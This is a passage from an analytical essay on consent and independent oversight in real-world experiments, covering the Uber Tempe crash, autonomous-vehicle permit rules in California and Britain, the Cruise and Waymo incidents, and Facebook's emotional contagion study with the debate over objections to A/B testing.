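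Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The offence was an undesignated felony, which a court could reduce to a misdemeanour if she completed her probation. The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road. Her lawyer argued that Uber shared the blame because it had removed the second employee, which made a crash inevitable.

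The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision and lack of measures against inattention as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's insufficient oversight. Green finds this inconsistent in *Death By Uber 4*, because investigators described a loss of vigilance that was bound to happen and then named the person who suffered it as the main cause.

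Green's objection has some merit, but Vasquez's behaviour went beyond an ordinary lapse. If the NTSB's account is right, she set up a phone before leaving the garage and looked at it throughout the trip, against a rule she knew. Most operators may lose focus at times without streaming a show. Her conduct does not explain why Uber, which had already caught 18 people using their phones, had nothing in the car to stop another distracted operator from hurting someone.

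*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the Arizona State Law Journal, raises the question of whether anyone in Vasquez's position could reasonably have responded instantly. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to respond usefully. But her job was to watch the road without waiting for an alarm, and it is harder to say whether a company can reasonably expect a person to do that alone for hours.

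### What Uber and Arizona changed

Uber stopped all testing on public roads the day after the crash. A week later, Ducey suspended its permission to test in Arizona. In May, the company closed its Tempe operation and laid off Vasquez. It resumed testing in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph.

The new tests had two people in each car. If the driver looked away for several seconds, a camera system sounded a chime and alerted a supervisor. Uber changed its radar frequency and worked with Volvo so that the factory braking could stay on. It also dropped the one-second delay, let the car brake hard to soften an unavoidable impact, and programmed the software to keep an object's history and account for the possibility of people crossing mid-block. In Uber's own simulation, the revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the original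 impact and avoided Herzberg.

Uber also set up a separate safety department and let any employee request a halt to testing over a safety concern. It made these changes quickly, which suggests that it could have added most of the missing safeguards earlier, although fixing the radar conflict took some engineering and low-speed tests are easier to make safe.

Arizona changed less. In October 2018, Ducey ordered the creation of an institute to research automated vehicles and help develop policy. But when the NTSB finished its investigation in November 2019, other companies could still test in Arizona just as Uber had. Tempe replaced the decorative brick path with rocks and added more signs.

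### A bystander and an employee

Herzberg was a bystander. Nobody had asked her to take part in the test, and she could not have withdrawn from it. She had no home address, according to the local fire department, and had been camping in the streets near Tempe. A person who lives outdoors spends more time around traffic than most, and seems unlikely to be among the first robotaxi customers. That is hard to reconcile with the Belmont principle of justice, even though Uber did not choose its route because of who lived along it.

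Vasquez had agreed to her job, and Uber had given her at least three weeks of training, including time on a closed course with motorised dummies. The job paid about $20 to $24 an hour with full benefits. That was good money for many of her colleagues, which gave them a reason not to complain about working alone.

The job also made it hard to pay attention. She had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode, and on her last trip the car prompted her to take over only once. Like Volvo's drivers on the test track, she had little reason to expect a failure. Two operators Uber fired for taking photos told Wired they would not have taken them with a colleague in the car.

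Agreeing to work as a test-car operator does not mean agreeing to be the last safeguard in a system that suppresses its own braking. An honest briefing would have told operators that the car might detect a hazard for several seconds without alerting them, and might not brake hard even when a collision was imminent. Knowing this might have made some of them more careful, but it would not have made any of them good at watching for rare events.

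### If a university had run the test

If a university had run the same programme with federal money, the project could have counted as research under the Common Rule, but Herzberg probably would not have been a human subject. The engineers wanted information about the car, and its sensors tracked her only so the software could avoid her. Crossing a public road also isn't private behaviour.

The pedestrians in Stanford's ghost-driver study counted as subjects, and on paper they had more protection from a car driven by a trained human than Herzberg would have had from one running unfinished software. A project designed to learn how people cross the street would be studying pedestrians. Someone could argue that a developer is also studying them when it uses recorded encounters to improve its predictions, but that seems a stretch for ordinary road testing.

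Vasquez came closer to being a research subject because a camera filmed her at work, but Uber used such footage to supervise staff. If the university had analysed operators' attention as part of its research, she would have been a subject. Otherwise, the university could have decided that its project involved no human subjects and needed no board review.

A cautious university might have treated its operators as subjects anyway. Its review board would then have had to ask whether the researchers had minimised the risks to them, and would probably have gone on to ask what happens when an operator looks away and why the car's factory automatic emergency braking was off. Researchers must also get a board's approval before changing a study, except to remove an immediate hazard, so the university would have had to justify dropping the second operator in advance. Repeated phone violations could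 have led the board to suspend the study.

A board could have missed the test's dangers. Few boards know much about braking software, and even with outside experts, a board might never have learned that the program discarded an object's history. Boards also have to weigh risks to subjects, and the person inside a large Volvo is fairly safe. Vasquez was not physically injured. A board that considered only her safety could have approved a test much more dangerous for people on foot.

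### Engineering, consent and independent review

A safety engineer could reply that consent had nothing to do with the crash, because a consent form would not have saved Herzberg, while working emergency brakes, a second operator or a camera that detected inattention might have. This is largely right. Uber could not have asked everyone who might cross the road for consent, and a public notice about test cars would not have helped the car recognise her. Vasquez already knew that she was not allowed to use a phone.

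But Uber made its engineering decisions without needing agreement from anyone who represented the people at risk. For example, action suppression delayed the brakes so that a false alarm was less likely to make the car brake hard and get hit from behind. This helped Uber and its operators, but pedestrians bore much of the risk if the alarm was genuine. People can normally refuse to take on a risk for someone else's research. When they can't, there is a strong case for someone independent of the developer to check that the risk is justified and as low as it can reasonably be.

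The NTSB reached a similar conclusion without discussing consent. It recommended that Arizona require developers to apply to test, with a plan for managing crashes and inattentive operators, and have a group of experts evaluate each application before granting a permit. It also asked NHTSA to require and evaluate safety self-assessments, which were then voluntary. Such reviews would work mainly by making developers do the safety engineering before they start testing.

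### What SAE J3018 recommends

SAE International, a standards body, published the first edition of its J3018 guidance in March 2015, three years before the crash. J3018 applies to road tests in which a person in the car supervises a prototype designed to do all of the driving, at least in some conditions. The first edition covered operator training and oversight, the choice of routes, gradual progress to more complex roads, and when the operator or the system should switch the automation off. It did not set performance criteria or test procedures.

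SAE substantially updated its *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing* in December 2020, adding an industry consortium's best practices for selecting, training and overseeing test drivers. Under the guidance, developers should check that added hardware and software do not interfere with the original vehicle's systems, and analyse how the connections between them could fail. Uber had found such interference with the Volvo's factory braking system, but dealt with it by switching that system off without fully replacing what it did. A developer following the guidance would look for a way to keep both systems working, as Uber eventually did.

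SAE's guidance on overseeing test drivers addresses the neglected camera footage. It also calls for managers to explain testing rules and any software updates that affect how the car performs, and for staff to report unexpected behaviour consistently so that engineers can find its causes. SAE assumes that the developer already follows a recognised process for identifying and reducing hazards, which Uber's self-driving division largely lacked.

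J3018 applies less well to the removal of the second operator. It recommends pairing novices with experienced testers, but Vasquez had been in the job for nine months and would hardly have counted as a novice. Her experience may have made her less attentive, because she had seen the car complete the route many times. A rule aimed at her situation would require either a second person in the car or real-time monitoring of the operator's attention until the developer had shown that the software could handle foreseeable hazards, such as a person crossing mid-block.

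The guidance is also voluntary. Arizona did not require Uber to follow the 2015 edition or to explain why it had not.

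## Road permits in place of consent

A company cannot ask everyone near its test cars for consent, so public authorities decide on those people's behalf, often by granting or refusing a permit. In California, permit holders' cars covered more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025, nearly half of them without a driver, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing paper for a legislative hearing.

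### Can a government agree on the public's behalf?

In *Mutual Benefit*, Goedicke, Chyi and colleagues (2024) argue that a road permit can take the place of consent under certain conditions. They compare road testing with emergency medicine, where an unconscious patient cannot agree to try a new device. American rules neither ban such research nor assume that everyone consents. A review board may approve it if researchers consult community representatives beforehand and publish the results afterwards. Goedicke and colleagues think a public authority's approval can serve much the same purpose for road tests, as long as the authority is well informed.

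A simpler argument is that governments already license teenagers to drive, which exposes everyone else to a risk that nobody accepted individually, and voters can remove officials who get such decisions wrong. Banning road tests would also hamper developers. In Reason Foundation's *The Critical Role of On-Road Testing for Automated Vehicle Development*, which favours permissive rules, engineers explain that they need real traffic to find out where their simulations are wrong. The Center for Auto Safety, a campaign group, wants no public testing until detailed national standards exist. Reason replies that those standards will depend partly on what developers learn from testing.

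The medical comparison is imperfect because the emergency rules require that the research might directly benefit the patient, whereas a pedestrian gains nothing from meeting a test car. The risk from new software is also not well known, unlike the risk from a learner driver.

Consultation doesn't guarantee influence, either. In January 2023 San Francisco's transportation authority, representing the people most exposed to Waymo's cars, asked state regulators to reject the company's plan for citywide commercial service. It cited emergency calls about stalled and erratic cars. Despite the objection, the state approved round-the-clock commercial service that August for both Waymo and its rival Cruise.

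The Teamsters (2026), a union that represents truck drivers, made a similar complaint when it sued California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) for allowing driverless heavy trucks without enough public input. The complaint looks weaker than San Francisco's because the union has jobs to protect and the DMV had held a workshop, a hearing and several rounds of written comments over 20 months.

Many people might accept a permit that imposed safety requirements. In a 2026 poll by Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, another campaign group, 81% of Americans were concerned about sharing the road with driverless cars, but 61% said minimum government safety requirements would address their concerns. A permit seems a defensible substitute for consent if the authority understands what it is approving and can stop the test when something goes wrong. California and the United Kingdom handle this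 very differently.

### California's permits

California's DMV issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and commercial deployment. It announced stricter conditions in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (April 2026). Ordinary cars must now complete 50,000 miles at each testing stage, and heavy vehicles 500,000. Developers must also submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough for its intended use.

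The DMV evaluates the safety case and may bring in outside experts. Before granting a deployment permit, it must give public notice and determine that the vehicle poses no "unreasonable risk", which the rules don't define, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). Officials therefore have wide discretion to decide how much danger the public should accept.

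The older rules left the DMV short of information because they required companies to report crashes, automation shutoffs and driver takeovers only for vehicles on a testing permit. Officials learned from social media and the news about cars that had stopped and blocked traffic. During a San Francisco power cut in December 2025, Waymo cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times, and the company kept one emergency dispatcher on hold for 53 minutes.

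Under both kinds of permit, developers must now report crashes, system failures, stranded cars and mileage. During testing, they must also report hard braking. Police can issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, but the California State Assembly found no specified penalty and no clear way for police to check that the company had passed the notice on.

California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* also lets the DMV reduce a fleet, limit its roads or hours, or require a person in the car. Previously, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, which it had done to two companies. It can impose the new restrictions immediately if it finds an "imminent hazard", and they stay in force even if the company requests a hearing.

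### Britain's trialling code and the 2024 Act

Britain requires no permit for an ordinary trial. Under the UK government's *Code of Practice*, last updated in November 2023, a company can test any level of automation on any road if it has a roadworthy vehicle, insurance, and a driver or operator, inside or outside the vehicle, who is ready to take over. The company should also prepare a safety case and publish a shorter version, but the code creates no new legal duty to do so. A court may consider a company's failure to follow the code. A council that dislikes a trial can suggest alternatives, but the code gives it no veto.

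The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 deals with cars that nobody has to supervise. Ministers may authorise such a car only if it can drive itself safely and legally, and the Act aims for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. It also creates permits for automated passenger services, including trials. In June 2025 the government said it expected to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027.

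| | California permits | UK trialling code | Automated Vehicles Act 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Test miles and a safety case, which the DMV evaluates | A safety case, which no official has to approve | Evidence that the car can drive itself safely and legally |
| Reporting | Crashes, system failures, stranded cars and mileage | Voluntary reports on the trial | Information duties, with criminal penalties for false or withheld safety information |
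| Public engagement | Public notice before a deployment permit; written notice to local authorities | Early contact with councils, police and the public; a published safety case | Consultation on safety principles; consultation with local bodies on passenger permits |
| Power to stop | The DMV can restrict, suspend or revoke | No permit to withdraw; companies plan their own pauses | The government can suspend or withdraw authorisation |

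Under the code, the public gets an explanation of the trial, but no independent official has to agree to it. This works tolerably well while a trained person supervises each car. Concerned that a trial could grow into something else, the UK government's ethics advisers recommended in *Responsible Innovation in Self-Driving Vehicles* (2022) that officials reassess safety if a company removes the safety driver, greatly expands its fleet or starts carrying customers. They also wanted local communities to influence a trial's times, places and maximum speeds.

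### What "as low as reasonably practicable" means

In British safety cases, companies usually promise to reduce risk to "as low as reasonably practicable". Under British law, this means a company must keep adding precautions until the cost, time and trouble of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. The company must also justify the risk that remains.

TRL's *StreetWise* (2019) is the public version of a safety case for trials by FiveAI, a British developer, in the London boroughs of Bromley and Croydon. TRL, a transport research company, listed hazards such as distracted safety drivers, unsafe acts by other road users and injuries to passengers, and FiveAI adopted precautions against them:

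- A safety driver sat at the wheel while a test engineer in the passenger seat monitored the software, and company policy limited driving time to prevent fatigue.
- The Ford Mondeo's factory safety features, including emergency brake assist, stayed on.
- The seven-mile route had a maximum speed limit of 30 mph, and TRL studied its record of serious collisions.
- Engineers tried each new feature in simulation and on a closed track before using it on the road.
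- After a serious incident, the company could ground the whole fleet.

Uber lacked several of these precautions in Tempe a year and a half earlier. FiveAI was a small company running a modest trial, so the precautions were evidently feasible.

The public version, however, gives no estimate of the remaining risk and does not list any precautions that FiveAI rejected as too expensive, so residents could see that the company had thought about safety but not judge whether it had done enough. TRL described itself as an independent assessor, although it wrote the safety case and belonged to the project's consortium. The insurer, Direct Line, was also a partner, but it at least stood to lose money if the cars hurt someone.

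### What Cruise left out

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, strained California's permit system in 2023. In August its cars blocked emergency responders and froze at intersections, and one collided with a fire engine. The DMV did not want to take every car off the road, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet.

On 2 October a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped. It then drove on, apparently to pull over, and dragged her about 20 feet, which injured her severely.

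The DMV said that Cruise had shown it a video that ended before the dragging, which Cruise disputed. A law firm hired by Cruise later concluded that staff had tried to show officials the full video but had internet trouble, but that they knew about the dragging and did not mention it. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise never got them back, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service the following year. Cruise also left the dragging out of a report to federal regulators, and in November 2024 it admitted filing a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

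According to its suspension order, the DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency, asked Cruise for the full video and received it on 13 October. Driverless Cruise cars had kept running in San Francisco for up to 11 days while the DMV did not know about the dragging. It suspended Cruise's permits 11 days after receiving the video. Participants in a study can question the researchers or leave if something seems wrong, but pedestrians depended on the DMV to question Cruise or stop the cars for them, and the DMV had at first relied on Cruise's account.

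The 2026 rules let the DMV suspend a permit immediately if a company misrepresents safety information, and let it request video and sensor data after a crash. But the rules only require cars to store data from the 30 seconds before a collision. Cruise's worst failure came after the collision, so a company could meet that requirement without keeping any record of a similar failure.

### Tesla's paying testers

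Tesla avoided the permit system. In October 2020 it began releasing a test version of its Full Self-Driving software to selected customers, and later offered the software to any buyer in North America. Customers paid thousands of dollars and agreed to watch the road and take over at any moment.

That duty to supervise meant the software legally counted as driver assistance, and it therefore faced lighter rules than software good enough to work without supervision. California's definition of an autonomous vehicle excludes systems that need a human to control or monitor them, so Tesla needed no permit for its customers' driving. If the software had counted as autonomous, California would have treated its use by ordinary customers as deployment, which requires the most demanding permit. The British code was not written for driver assistance either.

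Tesla can fairly say that its customers volunteered, could switch the system off, and remained legally responsible for driving. A large fleet also encounters unusual situations that a small one would miss. But California requires test drivers of autonomous cars to have special training, three years' driving experience and no drink-driving conviction in the past ten years. Tesla's customers needed an ordinary licence and, for a time, a good score from software that monitored their driving. Volvo's track experiments showed how easily ordinary drivers come to rely on a car that usually works.

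Bystanders to Tesla's test of its driving software were worse off than bystanders to Waymo's or Cruise's tests, because no authority had approved Tesla's test on their behalf. Federal regulators acted only after the software was in use. In February 2023 Tesla recalled about 363,000 cars because the software could roll through stop signs or go straight from a turn-only lane. In October 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation into four crashes in poor visibility, one of which had killed a pedestrian.

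### How many miles would prove a car safe?

Even a diligent regulator can't know the risk of death from a new system when it grants a permit. Suppose a fleet has driven *N* miles without killing anyone. If deaths happen independently at a constant rate of *r* per mile, the chance of no deaths in *N* miles is e^(−*rN*). The 95% upper bound on *r* is the rate at which that chance is only 5%. Setting e^(−*rN*) to 0.05 gives *r* = 2.996/*N*, or roughly 3/*N*.

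Human drivers in the United States killed 1.26 people per 100 million miles in 2023. A developer would need about 240 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its system does better. The required distance grows as human driving gets safer. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) puts the 2025 rate at 1.10, which raises the distance to about 273 million miles. NHTSA's estimate for the first quarter of 2026 is 0.99, but a full year is a better comparison because the rate varies with the season.

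A system with half the 2025 death rate could easily fail this test, because it would have only a 22% chance of driving 273 million miles without a death. If one death occurred, the developer would need about 430 million miles in total to support the same conclusion.

California's permits require far less. An ordinary car can qualify for driverless deployment after 100,000 test miles, and a car a hundred times as deadly as the average human driver would have about a 90% chance of covering that distance without killing anyone. The mileage requirement can expose frequent faults, but it provides almost no evidence about the risk of death. The DMV could not sensibly require 273 million miles before deployment, since the developer would have to expose the public to the unknown risk to measure it.

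The risk to bystanders is even more uncertain. Pedestrians make up less than a fifth of US road deaths, so a developer's cars would have to drive well over a billion miles without killing a pedestrian to show that they kill fewer pedestrians than human drivers do. The average human rate includes drunk and reckless drivers, so it is an easier standard to meet than the careful and competent driver in the British Act. Developers also keep changing their software, so miles driven by an old version may be weak evidence of how safe a new one is.

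### What injury data can show sooner

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so they give useful evidence earlier. Between 2021 and mid-2026, developers reported 218 injury crashes and two deaths to NHTSA. Allowing for chance, a count of two is compatible with an underlying average of about 0.2 to 7.2. For a count of 218, the range is 190 to 249, which is much narrower relative to the count. Regulators can therefore estimate an injury rate fairly precisely while the death rate is still very uncertain.

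According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Waymo reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes and 95% fewer serious ones than comparable human drivers. *Fortune* reported in November 2026 that Waymo's analysis covered more than 270 million driverless miles. An 82% reduction over that distance is too large to be luck. The remaining doubts are about the comparison, because Waymo produced the figures itself and human drivers do not report every minor crash.

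Low injury rates make a low death rate more likely but do not guarantee it. Of the 218 injury crashes, 183 caused minor injuries and only seven caused serious ones. A system could avoid most minor collisions and still have a rare fault that kills, such as failing to recognise a person lying in the road.

### Waymo's suspension from the freeways

An average can also hide a danger to one group of people. In April and May 2026, Waymo recorded 13 incidents of its cars entering closed freeway construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* reported that the company stopped using freeways in May and recalled 3,871 vehicles in June. Waymo resumed freeway driving later in the year.

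On 5 November three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). The restriction covered driverless testing as well as commercial rides (*DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways*, 2026).

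Waymo said nobody had been hurt on Route 101 and called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". It paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets too, but kept operating on city streets and testing on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel. To have the restriction lifted, Waymo must show the DMV that its system reliably detects and responds to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards. By 30 November Waymo had announced two more recalls, one of which still had no fix, according to *Carscoops*.

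The DMV was right to act despite Waymo's good record. Fewer crashes elsewhere in the city don't protect construction workers if the cars keep driving into closed work zones. The agency also had a better tool than it had with Cruise, because it could keep the cars off the roads where they were failing and leave the rest of the service running. It acted before anyone was injured, though only after Waymo's first fix had failed. The public didn't learn of the restriction until 17 November, six days after it took effect.

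### Does the public have a right to the test data?

Goedicke and colleagues argue that developers owe the public data in return for the risk. The companies gain most of the knowledge from a test while people near the cars bear much of the danger, which conflicts with the Belmont principle of justice. Medical researchers ease a similar tension by publishing their results. Goedicke and colleagues also cite safety, because a road layout that confuses one company's cars may confuse another's. They want developers to share detailed records of crashes, near-crashes and times the automation disengaged, through an organisation that both sides trust.

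Developers have reason to object, because they compete on this data and a company that must hand it to rivals may invest less in collecting it. Recordings also show identifiable people who never agreed to appear in them, so careless sharing would wrong bystanders again. Sharing data also does nothing to help the person a test car hits.

The argument is stronger as a claim about what makes a permit legitimate. If officials are to agree to a risk on the public's behalf, the public needs some way to check their judgement. Mileage, crashes and near misses, broken down by software version and type of road, would let outsiders estimate injury rates and notice when a problem returned after a fix, without access to raw video. Waymo's June recall report already worked a little like this, since every other developer could learn from it that a driverless car might fail to handle closed construction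 zones.

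## Facebook's emotional contagion experiment, 2012 to 2014

Companies constantly run experiments on their websites without a permit from any authority. In an A/B test, software randomly assigns users to different versions of a product, such as two ways of ranking a news feed. It compares the groups on an outcome the company cares about, such as clicks or time spent. Because the assignment is random, the groups should be alike on average in everything else, so a difference too large to be luck must come from the change. Google once ran 41 experiments to find the shade of blue that got the most clicks on ads, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *Informed consent in social media research* (2014).

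Companies also check that the split was random. *Power Analysis Is Essential* (2026) describes an advertising test that was meant to divide views equally between two designs, but one received 65,495 and the other 83,331. Chance cannot plausibly explain a gap that large, so the two audiences may have differed from the start.

Users rarely know about these tests, but the risk is usually minimal because most tests compare things like wording or layout, as *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* points out. Facebook's best-known experiment, however, tried to change how people felt.

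### A week of altered news feeds

Facebook users' friends post more than anyone can read, so an algorithm chooses what appears in each person's News Feed. From 11 to 18 January 2012, Facebook changed that selection for 689,003 people. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) reported the results in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences (PNAS). Kramer worked at Facebook, and the other two were at Cornell University during the study. The three researchers wanted to know whether emotions spread through text alone. Some earlier research had suggested instead that friends' happy posts make people feel worse.

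Software labelled a post positive or negative if it contained at least one word from the matching list. In one group, each positive post had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out whenever the person loaded their feed, depending on their user ID. Another group lost negative posts in the same way. Each group had its own control group, which lost a similar share of posts at random. The withheld posts stayed on friends' pages and could appear in the feed later. The only stated condition for selection was that a person viewed Facebook in English.

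About 155,000 people in each of the four groups posted something that week. The outcome was the percentage of positive and negative words in their own posts:

| Posts withheld | Change in positive words | Change in negative words |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Down 0.1 percentage points (d = 0.02) | Up 0.04 points (d = 0.001) |
| Negative | Up 0.06 points (d = 0.008) | Down 0.07 points (d = 0.02) |

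The figure *d* is the difference between groups divided by the usual spread between people. These effects are tiny. People whose feeds had positive posts removed used about one fewer positive word in every thousand. If word use followed a bell curve, a *d* of 0.02 would mean that a random person from this group had a 50.6% chance of writing less positively than a random person from the control group.

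The effect on how much people wrote was easier to see. People shown fewer positive posts wrote 3.3% fewer words, and those shown fewer negative posts wrote 0.3% fewer.

### What word counts show about mood

Kramer and his co-authors concluded that friends' emotions on Facebook influence our own. They measured emotion by using software to count positive and negative words in people's posts. Earlier studies had found that these counts correlate with people's reports of their well-being and with physiological measures. But the researchers didn't ask anyone how they felt, and "I am not happy" contains a positive word. People may also copy the tone around them without sharing the feeling. The researchers replied that copying cannot explain why people who saw fewer negative posts used more positive words. That reply isn't conclusive, because removing negative posts leaves a more cheerful feed to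 copy.

The results therefore show that the feed slightly changed what people wrote, and are weaker evidence that it changed their mood. They don't support the Mail Online's claim that Facebook "made users depressed", which NHFT Libraries Daily Health News' *Emotions manipulated in Facebook study* (2014) criticised. A few vulnerable people could still have had a bad week even though the average effect was small, and the researchers described no attempt to screen them out. The researchers also argued that even the smallest effect mattered at Facebook's scale, where it would amount to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day. That argument makes it hard to dismiss the possible harm as negligible.

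### How the study escaped review

Cornell's research ethics board decided that the project fell outside its programme for protecting human subjects because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes. In effect, the board treated the Cornell researchers as using data Facebook already had. Susan Fiske, who edited the paper for PNAS, likewise called the data a "pre-existing dataset" and said the journal should not second-guess the board, according to The Laboratorium's *The Facebook Emotional Manipulation Study* (2014). That source is an index of documents on the case.

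That description is hard to reconcile with the paper's list of contributions, which credits both Cornell researchers with helping to design the research. Only Kramer ran the experiment and analysed the data, but helping to plan an intervention is more than studying old records. The journal relied on Cornell's board, and the board relied on the fact that Facebook had done the work. Facebook did not have to follow the Common Rule, and nobody independent examined the plan before the experiment began.

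The researchers wrote that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's Data Use Policy, which every user does when opening an account. They reasoned that software had analyzed the posts and no researcher had read them. Critics objected to Facebook's manipulation of people's feeds, which this argument about privacy does not address. The policy in force during the experiment dated from September 2011, and Forbes reported that Facebook did not add "research" to it until four months after the experiment.

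Adding the word "research" to Facebook's data use policy before the experiment would have made little difference. A general policy falls short of the Belmont standard for consent because it cannot explain the purpose and risks of a study not yet planned. Users also did not know about the experiment and could not have left it without leaving Facebook.

A review board might still have approved the study, as the bioethicist Michelle Meyer argued at the time. Telling people in advance which posts would disappear could well have changed what they wrote, and a board could reasonably have judged the risk minimal. The board would probably have asked about debriefing. Facebook could have sent every participant a message afterwards, but the paper mentions no plan to do so.

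PNAS responded to the public outcry in July 2014 but kept the paper in print. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, editor-in-chief Verma (2014) noted that PNAS policy requires adherence to the Common Rule, but that Facebook had no duty to follow it and the editors had thought it appropriate to publish the paper. Verma still found it "a matter of concern" that Facebook's methods might not have fully respected informed consent and the chance to opt out.

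The Petrie-Flom Center observed that the controversy would not have arisen if Facebook had used the same experiment only to adjust its feed. That gives companies a reason to keep their experiments secret, although publication lets outsiders find the flaws.

### Facebook's internal review

In October 2014, Facebook's chief technology officer acknowledged in *Research at Facebook* that the company should have considered non-experimental methods, had more senior people review the study and explained it better (Schroepfer, 2014).

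Emotional contagion could be studied without an experiment. In *Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social Media*, Ferrara and Yang (2015) observed what a random sample of Twitter users saw and wrote during one week, without altering anything. But friends often post alike because they live through the same events, which can be mistaken for contagion. Ferrara and Yang had to use a statistical model to account for such factors, whereas random assignment does so automatically.

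Schroepfer also announced a panel of senior staff to review research on particular groups, such as people of a certain age, and on deeply personal content such as emotions. Collaborations with academics would also get further review. The contagion study would have qualified both because it concerned emotions and because it involved academics. Fortune's *Facebook changing research methods after controversial mood study* (2014) noted that Facebook did not say whether outsiders would check its research, and that its data policy still let it run any experiment it considered appropriate. Meyer, writing for the Petrie-Flom Center (2014), asked whether the panel's lawyers and policy staff had any training in research ethics, and whether Facebook's scientists could appeal if it rejected a good study.

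*Research review at Facebook* (Jackman, 2016) describes a review process in which every proposal went to a research lead with ethics training, who could quickly approve routine work such as changing a button's colour. Sensitive proposals went to a group of five, who all had to agree that the benefits were clear and that the researchers had dealt with the possible harms. The group often consulted outside experts.

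This was better than no ethics review. But the five were all Facebook employees, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *W&L Law Review Publishes First-ever Disclosure of Facebook Internal Review Process*, so the group lacked the outside member that the Common Rule requires. The benefits they weighed included those to Facebook, and Jackman described no duty to tell users about a test before or after it. Some reformers have proposed independent review boards for consumer experiments partly for these reasons.

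Outsiders also have little way to check how a company handles its own research. In *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn* (2025), Sattizahn, a former researcher at Facebook's parent company, Meta, told US senators that Meta had responded dishonestly to claims that it erased data on child grooming. Those claims concern Meta's virtual-reality research and don't show that the review group failed, but they make it harder to rely on the company's assurances.

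### The A/B illusion

Meyer also led a group of scholars who wrote in Nature in July 2014 to defend the contagion study. They worried that "vitriolic criticism" would discourage valuable research, according to the IU McKinney School of Law. She later coined the term "A/B illusion" for what she saw as a mistake in many such controversies.

Suppose a company does not know whether version A or version B is better, and nobody would object if it gave either one to everyone. If it gives half its users A and the other half B, each person gets something they would have accepted anyway. Users did not consent to the test, but they would not have consented to the choice of a single version either, so objecting only to the test seems inconsistent. Objecting may also do harm, because the company might skip the test and give everyone the worse version.

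The education company Pearson, for example, randomly gave students software with different encouraging messages or none, and critics condemned the experiment. The students who got no encouragement attempted more problems, so a company that relied on instinct instead of testing could have given everyone the less effective version.

Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019), in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, tested for this pattern in 16 studies with 5,873 people. In the first, 413 people read about a hospital director trying to prevent deadly infections. Each person read one of three plans: print safety precautions on doctors' badges, put them on posters, or randomly assign patients to one or the other. On a five-point scale of appropriateness, people gave the badges an average of 3.93, the posters 4.35 and the experiment 2.74.

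The aversion to experiments also appeared when patients were already getting treatment roughly at random. In one scenario, each doctor at a walk-in clinic always prescribed the same one of two approved drugs, and patients saw whichever doctor was free. People still rated a formal experiment lower (d = 0.64), though the difference was much smaller in a second sample (d = 0.15) and not quite statistically significant. Healthcare workers showed the aversion about as strongly as the public.

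Meyer and colleagues analysed people's explanations in four of the studies. Among those judging an experiment, 18% complained about a lack of consent or notice. Fewer than 1% of those judging a single policy made that complaint, although the people subject to the policy had no more say than those in the experiment.

### Are people really averse to experiments?

Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, argued that much of this result came from comparing the wrong numbers. If 30% of people can't eat dairy and a different 30% can't eat peanuts, 60% have a reason to object to a test that randomly serves one or the other, even if none of them dislikes experiments. The same could have happened in Meyer's scenario about designing driverless cars, where 11.5% of people objected to one policy, 19% to the other and 28% to the experiment. If no one disliked both policies,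 30.5% would have had a reason to object to the experiment.

An experiment's rating should be compared with each person's rating of the policy they like least. Each participant had rated only one option, so Dietvorst and colleagues estimated the least-liked rating for seven scenarios and got 3.44, against 3.48 for the experiments. In six studies of corporate experiments, reported in *Critical condition*, the same three researchers found that people accepted an experiment when they accepted every version being tested, even if the experiment involved deception and no consent.

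Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments they compare*, answered by asking 1,955 people to rate all three options:

| Scenario | Each person's lower-rated policy (average) | Experiment (average) | Ranked experiment best | Ranked experiment worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital safety checklist | 3.63 | 3.33 | 37% | 46% |
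| Drugs at a walk-in clinic | 3.86 | 3.47 | 59% | 37% |
| Genetic testing | 3.65 | 3.17 | 23% | 55% |
| Retirement plans | 3.77 | 3.36 | 34% | 49% |
| Driverless cars | 3.31 | 3.62 | 42% | 31% |

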